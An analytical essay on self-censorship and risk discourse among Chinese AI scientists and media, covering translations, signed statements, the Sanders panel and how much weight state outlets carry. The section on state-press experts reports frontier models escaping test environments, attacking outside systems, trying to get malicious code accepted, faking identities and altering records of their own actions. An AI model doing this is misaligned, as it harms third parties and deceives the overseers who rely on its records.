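Some writers softened the wording. A Chinese headhunting firm's translation of Amodei's essay replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", and a separate summary discussed "misuse for seizing power" without specifying by whom. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news provider, made the heaviest cut. Its nearly complete translation kept Amodei's general discussion of authoritarian misuse but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat.

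The author thinks individual writers and editors probably made the cuts without instructions from the state, because the essays are freely accessible in China and some sources dealt openly with the passages about China. The author adds that readers may be more interested in new technology than in geopolitics. That could explain why few outlets covered "Superintelligence Strategy", but not why a translator would replace one name with a vaguer phrase or an editor would remove a single paragraph from a long essay. Self-censorship explains those changes better, but this is an inference, since the author does not report asking any of the writers or editors why they made them.

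The gap between 60 and 18 per cent is harder to interpret. With a little over 20 articles on each essay, it amounts to roughly 12 articles against 4. China is central to the story in "AI 2027", so a summary that leaves China out has to change the plot. Amodei's essay surveys several risks and is easier to shorten. Amodei also attacks the Party by name, which gives an editor more reason to be careful.

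An earlier, smaller study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, found a similar pattern in nine items, mostly from the first few days after the essay "AI 2027" appeared in April 2025. An article on two large sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline with every reference to China removed. The most faithful retelling was presented as science fiction and included Taiwan and the theft of American models, but it had only 24 views. Another blog discussed a Chinese AI that betrays its creators but called the country "East Big" instead of China.

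A Zhihu thread on "AI 2027" had more than 155,000 views, and many commenters complained that the essay was biased against China. Their interest in the politics weakens the explanation that audiences only wanted to hear about technology. The thread also shows that people could openly discuss the rivalry between China and the United States when they took China's side.

The same study describes an omission that could easily mislead. Someone uploaded 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the "AI 2027" authors to the video site Bilibili, with Chinese subtitles. The upload left out the sections on the race with China, misaligned AI, and whether superintelligence could transform science. The uploader may have been avoiding politics, or may have grown tired of subtitling. One reader of the study suggested analysing American and other Western coverage in the same way. Without that comparison,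 nobody knows how many Western summaries also leave out China.

Both studies measured what media workers and members of the public did with foreigners' words, not what Chinese scientists say or avoid saying. But they do raise a problem for anyone who studies the scientists through press reports. An editor who cuts a sentence about the Party from Amodei could cut one from Zeng too, and readers would then wrongly think Zeng had left it unsaid.

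### Liu Shengyu and the censors

One Chinese AI researcher did say that he was leaving something out. Liu Shengyu (刘胜与) works for DeepSeek, writing kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on its chips. On 14 September 2026 he posted an essay on his WeChat blog with a title that translates roughly as "I have to bury my talent in yesterday". He expected AI to write kernels as well as he did within six months or a year, and he mourned the loss of work he loved. He kept improving the kernels because he thought other companies would make him obsolete anyway.

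Near the end he described two possible futures. In one, communism, AI greatly raises output and living standards. In the other, corporations dominate society, as in the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. After a sentence on communism he broke off, writing "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise" (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He then wrote that he did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to share advanced AI, and that letting Anthropic control it would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies.

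The post was still online on 18 September, and the state-owned outlet Yicai had covered it sympathetically. Zhang reports that DeepSeek had neither supported Liu nor asked him to remove the post. 网易's *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络，《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》是在反击Anthropic吗* (2026), a commentary from the news site Guancha, quotes a comment that Chinese models had begun to hit back at Anthropic through an engineer rather than a public relations department. Liu was not pleased with this reading. On 15 September he wrote that he had wanted to say goodbye to the days of coding by hand, not to dwell on Anthropic's faults. *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议* (杨, 2026) reports that he also said he spoke for himself and not for his company.

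Liu's aside is direct evidence of self-censorship, unless he was joking. It is also surprising, because communism is the Party's official goal and he was describing it favourably. He seems to have feared that any unofficial remark about it might cause trouble. He made no similar aside about his Hitler comparison, which was far more offensive but had a foreign target that few Chinese officials would defend.

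His essay also has a less obvious omission. He worries that a few people will control the best AI, and asks whether power will come to matter more than intelligence, but he considers only companies as possible controllers, never a state. Perhaps he was afraid to mention one, or perhaps he believes that DeepSeek's policy of publishing its models prevents any government from monopolising them. Liu is a young engineer, not an adviser to ministers, so his caution is a poor guide to how Yao or Xue decides what to say.

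The essay changed as it spread. *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏*, 龙's reprint for Wall Street News, lacked the aside about the censors. It also had asterisks in place of some of the characters in "Hitler", "atomic bomb" and one mention of Anthropic, a common way of getting sensitive words past automatic filters. Liu, an editor or somebody else could have made these changes. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek算子负责人：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》* (2026) retold the comparison, replacing Anthropic with "some foreign AI companies" and Hitler with "extremist forces", but attached the original text as an image. DoNews' *我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧* described the first future as one of greatly liberated productivity, without the word "communism". It also presented the essay as an attack on American calls to slow AI down, but those calls do not appear in the Wall Street News reprint.

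Chinese outlets toned down an attack on an American company as well as Amodei's attack on the Party. Some of their caution is about inflammatory words, regardless of the target, so a softened passage in a Chinese article is not by itself a sign that someone was protecting the Party.

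## Signing foreign statements and speaking to foreign audiences

Signed foreign statements are better evidence than press reports of what a Chinese scientist will endorse in public, because the signature is attached to a fixed text that anyone can read, while a newspaper can cut a scientist's remarks. A signature still doesn't prove that the signer believes every sentence or signed without official approval. One Chinese signatory of the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development said he supported its concerns but did not agree with everything in it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong who also signed, was thinking partly about students' homework. His university planned to ask students not to use ChatGPT for a semester while it worked out a policy.

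### Four texts and their Chinese signatories

| Text | Signatories among the seven leading scientists | Main demand | Compared with the official line at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Zeng | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Well beyond it |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Zeng, Zhang | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Stronger language, no specific policy |
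| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from October 2023 | Yao, Zhang, Zeng, Xue and Huang, at different meetings | Registration, audits, red lines and shutdown | Partly in line, but beyond it on international checks |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Yao, Zhang, Zeng and, by Zeng's account, Xue | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | Well beyond it |

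*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Five weeks later, China's Politburo gave nearly the opposite advice, telling the country to take the development of AGI seriously while guarding against its risks.

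Zeng kept defending the letter. In a May interview with the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (沈湫莎 2023, *对话曾毅*), he complained that AI companies were all rolling out large models while few people discussed how to prevent the risks. He said six months was only a proposal and would not be long enough to think those risks through.

Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and a younger Tsinghua professor among more than 370 early signatories. The organisers confirmed each name by email or personal contact, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so forgery is unlikely. "Extinction" was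 a stronger word than Chinese officials were using, but the statement committed nobody to a policy. Seven weeks after its release, China's ambassador told the United Nations Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI.

Zeng and Zhang signed that statement with their academic titles. Five days after its release, the state newspaper *Global Times* published an article by Zeng on the need for global regulation. The copy on his research centre's website, *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (Zeng, 2023), lists his seat on the national AI governance committee, a seat not listed beside his name on the extinction statement.

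The International Dialogues have produced longer texts with more recommendations for governments. At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, Yao, Zhang and Zeng joined Western scientists in warning that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity within decades. They wanted governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres, require independent audits and be able to shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies.

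CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the text in both languages. The Chinese version keeps all of these demands and the reference to existential risk (生存性风险), but slightly softens one sentence. In English, the sentence says that even AI that does what its designers intend could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". The Chinese version uses 社会机制 ("social mechanisms") for "institutions", which is less likely to make a reader think of the government.

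Xue and Huang attended the Beijing meeting of March 2024, where the group drew up its red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would make a country's access to global markets depend on whether its AI regulations passed an international audit. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting that September, repeated the idea of using market access to enforce global standards. The Chinese government's proposal of October 2023 had supported discussion of an international AI institution within the United Nations, but it also stressed national sovereignty, which would be hard to reconcile with outside inspectors who could trigger trade penalties.

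The London text of April 2026 is easier for any government to accept. Its main warning, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), is that non-state attackers with little technical skill will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. This focus might reflect political caution, but AI systems were also becoming much better at hacking, which would have worried the scientists anyway.

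The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is the clearest departure from Chinese policy. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported developing it.

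Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the organiser, the Future of Life Institute, also lists Peng Zhang, an AI company executive. He is presumably the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu, who had signed the Beijing red lines.

Stuart Russell, one of the Western signatories, interpreted the statement more mildly. He said the group was not asking for a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only for adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. On that interpretation, the statement is fairly close to the Chinese idea of security as a baseline. But the statement explicitly calls for a "prohibition", and there is no sign that the official Chinese line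 included one. MIRI had good reason to look for Chinese officials calling for a halt, but its memo of encouraging statements lists none. The statement's condition about public support is also unusual for China, because it would give ordinary people a veto over a national technology project.

The scientists differed in which statements they signed. Yao was not among the three Chinese names that TechNode found on the extinction statement. Huang, who wants safety work to speed up without slowing development, is listed as a signatory only for the Beijing meeting on the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Gao, who considers AGI a distant possibility, is not listed there at all. These differences fit the scientists' known opinions and look more like individual decisions than signatures collected by an office. The organisers also chose whom to invite, which could explain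 some of the pattern.

### Permission and cost

It is not publicly known whether any of the scientists asked permission to sign. They may not have needed it for an open letter, which takes a few minutes to sign online. Officials could easily have learned of Zeng's support for a pause from the news.

The Chinese authorities knew about the Dialogues and, at the very least, let them continue. The day after drafting their red lines in Beijing, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. They met officials again after the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, which Zhou Bowen attended and his laboratory helped to host. The Chinese signatories at Beijing, Venice and Shanghai included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The state was already restricting some AI experts' travel by April 2026. That month, Yao and Zhang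 went to London for three days at the Royal Society, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research.

The titles that scientists sign under may make it easier for the government to tolerate their signatures. The Dialogues list Xue as a dean and institute director and omit his work for the State Council. When Yao and Zeng signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*, the organisers added that affiliations were for identification only and did not imply institutional endorsement. A government can ignore such a text without adopting it or punishing the professor who signed it.

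Zeng is the best case for judging how much signing harms a scientist, because he signed early and often. Within two weeks of the pause letter, his research centre had surveyed 566 people across China about it and prepared to publish the results in *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023). By then, the state newspaper China Daily had carried a sympathetic opinion piece, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023). Zeng briefed the United Nations Security Council that July and later joined a UN advisory body on AI.

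Zeng suffered no penalty for signing that outsiders could see. This weakens the argument that signing shows independence, but it doesn't suggest that he was insincere, since people also say what they believe when it is safe. His signatures are better evidence of his opinions than of his courage. A signature on a new pause letter would be stronger evidence of independence, now that Beijing has publicly rejected a slowdown.

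### Who would have to stop

Some Americans suspect that calls for restraint would mainly hold back American laboratories. If so, Beijing would have good reason to let its scientists sign. The pause letter gives this suspicion some support. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, described its target as "a very small pool" in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), and in March 2023 few if any Chinese companies were close to training a model stronger than GPT-4.

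Suppose an American laboratory was 12 months ahead of a Chinese one and both obeyed the letter. The American laboratory would stop for six months, while the Chinese one, still below the GPT-4 threshold, could keep training and cut the gap to six months.

Leading Chinese technology companies nevertheless told reporters that they did not want a pause or a slowdown, according to a caption in China Daily. They may have worried that a moratorium would spread to their own work, or that investors would lose interest in AI. Signing the letter put Zeng at odds with his own country's industry as well as with OpenAI.

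The superintelligence statement has no such threshold. It calls for a worldwide prohibition that would stop any company trying to build superintelligence, and by then that included Chinese companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced superintelligence as his company's goal in September 2025, a month before the statement came out, so a Chinese scientist who signed was asking Alibaba to stop too. The prohibition would still hurt the leader more than a follower, because the leader would lose its chance to get there first.

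The Dialogues' proposals would burden both countries. China already required companies to register many of their public AI services with the regulator, so mandatory registration would be a bigger change for the United States. But international audits and verification would require China's secretive government to let outsiders check how it supervises its own laboratories. A Chinese official drafting a text to embarrass the Americans would have had little reason to include them. Western scientists may have proposed those passages, but Yao, Zhang, Zeng and Xue signed them.

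Even where a statement clearly favours China, that advantage better explains why officials might tolerate a scientist's signature than why the scientist signed. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement while running OpenAI, and Zhipu kept building models after its chief executive signed the red lines statement. People sign such statements for various reasons, and signing constrains a company very little until somebody enforces the terms.

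### The precedent of nuclear arms control

The signatories in Beijing compared their work to the cooperation between scientists and governments to prevent a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. China's nuclear scientists are a closer parallel to Yao and Xue than the Soviet or American ones. Since 1988, a group of Chinese weapons scientists and arms control specialists has held talks with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. These are Track 2 talks, in which experts from different countries meet unofficially, often with their governments' knowledge. Some of the Chinese participants came from the academy that designs the country's nuclear weapons, and they almost certainly needed approval to discuss arms control with Americans.

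An American who wanted to know how Beijing might react to a proposal could ask these people and expect both the question and the answer to reach officials. They also had their own expert opinions. The physicist Li Bin, for example, trained at the weapons academy and advised the Chinese delegation that negotiated the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996. He then spent years publishing on nuclear policy under his own name, at Tsinghua and at an American think tank.

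On some subjects, Chinese specialists' own opinions matched the government's message. They regularly told Americans that missile defences threatened China's small nuclear force, because the defences might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. This was the government's position, but a physicist could also reach it by calculation, and many American physicists agreed. An American listener could not have told from the statement alone whether the speaker was following instructions, but for most purposes did not need to, because the listener could check the calculation.

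The comparison is limited because nuclear scientists knew secrets that gave their remarks official weight, while Yao and Zeng mostly discuss published research. The AI scientists therefore have less need for permission to talk, but foreign governments also have less reason to assume these scientists know what Beijing will accept. Participants in both kinds of dialogue tend to agree on problems for which neither government is to blame. In February 2026, for example, an American non-profit and a Chinese arms control association issued a joint statement after Track 2 talks on biosecurity. They put the misuse of biology by non-state actors first among their concerns (NTI and CACDA 2026), much as the scientists in London did with cyberattacks two months later.

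### The Capitol Hill panel

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of AI's existential risks at the US Capitol. Zeng and Xue joined the roughly 75-minute event by video at 7 a.m. Beijing time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The other speakers were Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the group behind the pause letter, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Sanders disclosed Zeng and Xue's connections to the state when he introduced them, mentioning their seats on China's national AI governance committee. The transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

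Zeng went beyond the official line in his first answer. Sanders had asked whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Zeng replied that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported the superintelligence statement, and repeated that "we should stop superintelligence". He said that nobody had scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping it safe, and that the world was not ready for it. Xue spoke later and neither repeated the call nor distanced himself from it.

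Zeng based part of his case on mathematical logic. The mathematician David Hilbert had hoped to put all of mathematics on a basis that was complete, consistent and decidable, and Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed that this was impossible. Zeng concluded that a mathematical proof that an AI is completely safe may be impossible too. That inference is hasty, because Gödel's and Turing's results rule out a single method that settles every question of a certain kind, but engineers can still prove that a particular program, if it is simple enough, meets a particular condition. Today's large models are not simple, however, and nobody knows how to state "safe" as a precise condition. Zeng's advice to make AI as safe as possible before moving on is reasonable even if the theorems do not prove it.

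Zeng did not want to give up on powerful AI. He openly disagreed with Krueger, who thought human extinction was the most likely result of building superintelligence soon. Zeng hoped that a better design might produce a "super altruistic" AI that lived alongside people and animals, provided that people first learned to treat other species more kindly. This is an unusual position, and it would be strange for a government to script it for a spokesman.

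Zeng's other bold request was for people to "keep a very independent role from scientists to tell the truth to the world". He said scientists should speak from the perspective of science and not of "benefit". Taken literally, this conflicts with the Party's claim to lead scientific work in China. But earlier in the discussion Zeng had complained about companies that exaggerate what their AI understands, and he noted approvingly that all four guests came from science or science policy, so he may have meant independence from business. A Chinese official could accept that meaning, though Sanders's audience could have heard a broader one.

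Much of the rest matched official policy. Zeng said AI should never control nuclear weapons, a position Xi had already agreed on with President Biden, and praised new Chinese rules that limit how closely chatbots can imitate companionship with children. Xue explained that China regulates in steps, starting with principles, then general laws on data and cybersecurity, then rules for each new technology. He said the government works with companies to find risks and avoids heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. He called this approach balanced but admitted that it had "weaknesses and problems here and there". The only one he described was that rules always lag behind technology, a criticism that regulators in other countries also make of their own rules.

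Xue's objection to the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the United States and China was also close to the official line, but his argument for it was weak. He said that the leading companies might one day come from somewhere else, and that the real contest was a global one to build the best model that was also safe and reliable. But China and the United States could still be racing each other if other countries were competing too, and China's leaders do want to catch up. A Chinese vice premier was franker at Davos in January 2025, when he warned of "reckless competition among countries", as MIRI records. Xue's proposal for "safe zones", in which the two countries could work on safety standards despite their rivalry, was more convincing.

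Neither man discussed what Beijing would have to do if the world stopped building superintelligence. They named no Chinese company that should stop, and did not mention the Chinese military or the Party's use of AI. In a comment under the transcript, a reader regretted that nobody had raised the danger of political elites using AI to make their rule permanent. Sanders is partly responsible, because he asked his Chinese guests about regulation, children and the lessons of history, but never asked whether China would accept the prohibition that Zeng had just endorsed.

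A week later Xue's institute, Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, published an account of the event, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). It kept the warning that AI could become uncontrollable and gave Xue's proposals in detail. It left out Zeng's call to stop superintelligence, his plea for independent scientists and Xue's admission of weaknesses. Leaving out "stop superintelligence" looks like caution, because it was the most newsworthy thing either Chinese guest said. The focus on Xue means little, since an institute naturally gives most space to its own director.

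### The reaction in Washington

Some critics objected before anyone had spoken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on social media that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought them overstated. He said Americans should ask about child safety and lost jobs but should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" to do so. Republican congressman Pat Harrigan said Beijing was locking up its own AI companies while Sanders offered it a seat at the table.

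The *Washington Post* editorial "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous" said that Zeng and Xue made the case for the United Nations to create guardrails. The transcript gives this little support. Xue mentioned UN bodies only in his list of fragmented international efforts, and Zeng mentioned the UN only when recalling his speech to the Security Council.

Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders answered the early critics on the day of the panel. He told reporters that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones. He added that competition between the two countries did not rule out cooperation to keep AI from threatening humanity.

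This was a good answer to Sobolik's claim that Americans should not hold such discussions with China at all, since Trump was about to visit Beijing and the White House was considering putting AI on the agenda. It was a weaker answer to the suspicion behind that claim, that Zeng and Xue could only repeat what the Party wanted Americans to hear. Sanders could have answered that suspicion better by waiting a few hours and quoting Zeng, who told an audience in a Washington committee room that the world should stop building something Chinese companies were also trying to build. Bessent, by contrast, wanted the United States to set the rules, and would presumably have objected to sharing that power with Zeng and Xue even if he were certain they were sincere.

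## What coverage in official media does and does not show

Xue's institute omitted Zeng's call to stop superintelligence from its account of the Capitol Hill panel, but other Chinese institutions have been less cautious. Some of the most alarming statements about AI published in China in 2026 appeared in Party or state newspapers and journals. Whether such a statement reflects Beijing's own opinion depends on the outlet, the format and the byline, though foreign readers tend to assume that it does.

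### How analysts rank Chinese outlets

Specialists in Chinese foreign policy had a way of weighing official words long before AI became a diplomatic subject. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, studied how Beijing had warned its opponents before using military force. They ranked each warning by the standing of the person or institution that issued it, on three separate scales:

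| | Leaders | Official protests | *People's Daily* commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | General secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| Second | Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Third | Minister or head of a Central Committee department | Statement by the ministry's spokesman | Observer article |
| Lowest | Provincial Party chief or governor | Remark at a routine press briefing | Other special bylines |

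*People's Daily* is the only newspaper in the table because it speaks in the name of the Central Committee. Its editorials and commentator articles give its position as an institution, but most of its contents, including news reports and signed articles, do not. Commentary from the news agency Xinhua is authoritative only if the agency issues it as an authorised statement. By this test, Xinhua's July 2026 commentary about not putting AI in shackles carries much less weight than the Xi speech it explained.

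China's warnings to Vietnam in 1978 came from increasingly authoritative sources. Regional officials made the first protests about border incidents in July. On 10 November China used a *People's Daily* editorial to tell Hanoi not to ignore its warnings, and on 25 December the paper published another, titled "Our Forbearance Is Limited". China attacked on 17 February 1979. In 1991 *People's Daily* published nothing more authoritative than commentator articles about moves towards independence in Taiwan, and Beijing did not use force. The same threatening phrases often appear in minor articles that mean little, so Godwin and Miller advise that "it is the authority of the source, not the themes themselves, that merits attention".

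The method is harder to apply to AI. Godwin and Miller followed disputes in which statements appeared every few days and grew harsher, whereas an analyst of AI policy may have one striking article and nothing to compare it with. Formats also change. The "observer" byline reappeared in *People's Daily* in August 1999 after being absent since the 1960s, and a reader who relied on old habits could easily have misjudged it.

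The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, is not in the table. State Media Monitor's *Qiushi* (2026) describes it as an institution directly under the Central Committee, and CSIS's *Original Source* calls it highly authoritative on the Party's ideology and how officials should put it into practice. Many of its articles are by ministers and provincial leaders, and Xi publishes there too. An unknown writer's article, unlike one by Xi, gets all its authority from the journal. That authority is considerable, because the editors work for the Central Committee and officials across the country will read the article as guidance.

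*Global Times* ranks much lower in authority, although foreign reporters quote it constantly. RAND's *The Signal and the Noise* (2021) examined threats that Hu Xijin, then the newspaper's editor, made against Australia. RAND's analysts judged that Hu was probably promoting his own line rather than delivering a government message, partly because other official outlets did not repeat the threats.

For AI, these sources suggest a rough order of authority. Xi's speeches and formal government statements rank first, followed by *People's Daily* editorials and commentator articles, then *Qiushi* essays by people without high office. Xinhua commentaries and papers such as *Guangming Daily*, which is aimed at intellectuals, rank below those. *Global Times* and *China Daily* rank lower still, because their editors write largely for nationalist readers and foreigners. Guancha, the Shanghai news site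 that reported Zeng's extinction speech in July 2026, is not an official outlet.

### Permission, promotion and endorsement

A published warning can have three kinds of official backing, which people often confuse. Permission means editors thought the warning was safe to print and nobody in authority stopped them. Promotion means editors or their superiors tried to bring it to more people, for instance by putting it on a front page, repeating it or translating it. Endorsement means a Party or state body issues the warning in its own name.

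The authorities can permit and promote a professor's signed article, but the article cannot amount to an official endorsement, because the words remain the professor's. A foreign ministry spokesman can endorse something without promoting it, in a single sentence that almost nobody reads. A large readership does not prove promotion either. State Media Monitor notes that distributing Party journals is a political task funded by Party dues and public subscription budgets, so *Qiushi* reaches offices across China regardless of its content.

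Some texts are also easier to get approved than others. An editor who reports that American researchers fear extinction can say he was only passing on the news. If a Chinese professor expresses the same fear, the editor has to decide whether that professor may do so in the newspaper. Expressing it in an editorial commits the newspaper itself to that view.

### Zeng Yi from *Global Times* to *People's Daily*

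Zeng's *Global Times* article of June 2023, published a month before his speech to the Security Council, shows that he was allowed to warn of catastrophe in a state newspaper. The paper's editors may have wanted foreigners to read a Chinese adviser who took the subject seriously. The article shows very little about the leadership's opinion.

*People's Daily* gave Zeng a much better platform on 9 January 2026, when it printed his conversation with Peng Fei, one of its commentators, under a headline that means "Why is the world paying attention to superintelligence?" Peng began with AI's rapid progress in 2025 and the enthusiastic discussion of AGI, then turned to superintelligence. Less than three months earlier, Zeng had signed the foreign statement calling for a prohibition on developing it.

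The Party's main newspaper promoted Zeng's views without endorsing them. It chose the subject and the guest and assigned a member of its staff to talk to him, but a conversation between two named people is a signed article, so the newspaper can later say that the views were Zeng's. Peng's job title, 本报评论员 ("this newspaper's commentator"), also identifies the institutional commentaries on Godwin and Miller's scale, so a hasty reader could mistake the page for one of them.

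The invitation suggests that officials have reasons to tolerate Zeng beyond his usefulness abroad. A state that wanted his warnings only for foreign audiences had no need to put him in a Chinese-language newspaper that officials read every morning. The editors had very likely heard about the prohibition statement, which had made news around the world, and evidently didn't think that signing it disqualified him.

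### Other experts in the state press

In the summer and autumn of 2026 the Chinese press had a reason to write about loss of control, because American companies had admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and entered other organisations' computers. *Guangming Daily* covered the incidents at length on 14 August. It reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found unauthorised behaviour in ten of 122 tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including an attempt to trick the maintainers of a software project into accepting malicious code.

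The newspaper's main Chinese expert was Shao Pengming, who runs an institute for technology strategy and security at Shenzhen Technology University. Shao said the models had pursued a goal through several steps without instructions, finding a flaw, gaining access and moving on to the next machine. He thought the important point was that AI's ability to act alone had crossed a new threshold while the safeguards had fallen behind, and that asking whether AI had suddenly run out of control missed this.

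Xiao Qian, a deputy to Xue Lan at Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, repeated the Party's phrase that not developing is the greatest insecurity, but also said that a major accident could weaken public trust in AI. The *Guangming Daily* reporter wrote that Hugging Face, the American platform that OpenAI's models had attacked, used a Chinese model from Zhipu to stop them. So readers learned about a real danger, but in a story where the Americans had caused it and a Chinese product had helped to end it.

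Hu Naying works on AI safety at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. On 28 October she reported in *Xinhua Daily Telegraph*, a newspaper published by Xinhua, that the institute's own tests had reproduced the problem. Under certain conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. She did not name the models or their countries. She described models that invented false identities and altered records of what they had done, and she wrote that a model may recognise a risk and carry on anyway.

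Hu also said the incidents did not show that AI in general had escaped control or was conscious, and that safeguards found in ordinary products had been switched off for some of the tests. She recommended independent testing before the release of highly autonomous models, fresh tests after major updates, and human confirmation before an AI system handles money, important data or industrial equipment. The article does not mention extinction, but an engineer might leave it out simply because the results were about computer break-ins, so the omission is poor evidence of political caution.

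Neither article counts as authoritative by Godwin and Miller's standard, but together they give a fair idea of what a Chinese expert can publish in the state press. Shao could say that safeguards had fallen behind what AI can do on its own, and Hu could describe deceptive models in detail and call for stronger independent testing before release. Both discussed AI in terms that regulators in Beijing would recognise.

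The experts whom official writers quote on the worst outcomes are often foreign. On 24 July 2026 *Qiushi*'s website, which publishes much more than the journal does, carried an article signed Zhong Yan and titled "Who should take the blame for AI's possible loss of control?" It described the attack on Hugging Face as something people had long feared, then cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely. It also presented Elon Musk as worried and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as sceptical. Zhong Yan concluded that more and more people considered the risk real and not science fiction.

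The article mentions no Chinese scientists, though Yao, Zeng and Xue had all said similar things. Perhaps a Nobel laureate impresses readers more. Foreign experts are also convenient because they can say that AI may escape control without anyone wondering whether the Party agrees, and because Zhong Yan wanted to blame American policy, which he thought left too much to the market. Whatever the reason, the article weakens the inference, which outsiders like to make, that when a Party outlet repeats an idea Chinese scientists have been promoting, the writer got it from them.

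### What Chinese readers saw in September 2026

During ten days in September 2026, the Chinese press had to deal with American warnings of catastrophe and an American proposal to slow down. Because the two came separately, it is easier to see that the press treated them differently.

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on the company's website about AI as an alien kind of mind. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that he also favoured "voluntary slowdowns" until companies shared safety standards. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post on X had 170 million views within a week. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what researchers believed and put the chance of AI killing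 everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces both posts.

Chinese outlets passed these warnings on quickly and without much softening. By the morning of 10 September, Guangming Online had reposted a Chinese-language *Global Times* report with "doomsday warning" in the headline. According to Cowhig's translation, the report said three Anthropic researchers feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade but did not think the danger was imminent. *Global Times* had taken the story from the American news site Axios, so it was reporting what foreigners had said without vouching for it.

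That afternoon the portal ifeng carried Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a long and vivid account of Pachocki's essay that could have left Chinese readers as frightened as any in California. The article explained that engineers grow modern AI like gardeners instead of designing it like carpenters, and that even the people who train a model cannot explain it line by line. It added that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems, and that humanity might be losing control of them.

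Some official commentators were already suspicious of American motives. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, had warned that talks on AI safety could turn into another attempt to contain China's technology.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then gave them a better target in his essay of 12 September. He asked AI companies to slow down, and Musk and Sam Altman said they agreed. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world", and that Washington should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He accepted that pacing AI worldwide would require Chinese cooperation, so from Beijing he appeared to be asking China to help keep itself behind.

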